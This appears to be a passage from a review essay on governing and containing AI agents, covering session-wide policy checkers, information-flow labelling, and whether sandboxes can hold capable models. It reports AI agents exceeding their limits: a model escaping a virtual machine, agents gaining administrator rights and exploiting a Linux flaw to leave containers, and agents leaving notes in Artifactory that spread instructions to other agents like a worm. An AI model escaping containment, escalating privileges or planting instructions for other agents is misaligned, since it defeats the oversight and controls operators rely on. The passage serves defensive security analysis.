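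Tallam (2026), of the AI company Kamiwaza, argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that the Saltzer–Schroeder principles apply unchanged to AI agents, but that the existing software for enforcing them needs to change. That software usually judges one request at a time, so it can miss harm that arises only from a sequence of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. Tallam proposes a checker that considers the whole session. An early implementation reaches a decision in a few millionths of a second, but Tallam has not tested the full design on working agents.

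Tracking a session this way repeats a problem seen in ADEPT-50, whose files became too restricted for almost anyone to read. A model mixes everything it reads, so the cautious rule is to treat its output as containing all of it, and soon every output carries the restrictions of every source. The researchers suggest measuring how much each source influenced the output, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

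The other main objection is that a capable enough model will find a way out of any sandbox. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one in July. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who had a security-specialised version of GPT-5.6 try to escape a standard virtual machine. The model got out often enough to convince the tester that such machines have "too much attack surface" to hold a model of this kind.

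This seems to contradict Anthropic's experience that standard isolation software holds. The difference may be that Anthropic was describing failures in products people use for ordinary work, while the tester's model was trying to escape. OpenAI's agents were somewhere in between. Some got administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandbox, and others later used a recently published Linux flaw to break out of a container, a lighter enclosure that shares the host's kernel. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk work, with two layers of network control around them in case one fails.

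Defenders of the old principles answer that OpenAI had not followed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to gaps in mediation, privilege and information flow, not to a limit on what containment can do. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, thought a freely available model from 2025 could have done much the same, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better.

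This is convincing about the message board, which better design would have prevented, but less so about the way out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so closing the gaps would have required either making a large commercial program flawless or keeping such programs out of the agents' reach. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory, as economy of mechanism would suggest.

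Matthew Green, a cryptographer also quoted by Willison, compared the notes in Artifactory to a computer worm, because instructions that one agent left there changed what other agents did. He pointed out that email and shared documents could also carry such instructions between people's personal agents. OpenAI could take away the package library, but an agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers. For such agents, the main remaining protection is to limit what they can do after reading one.
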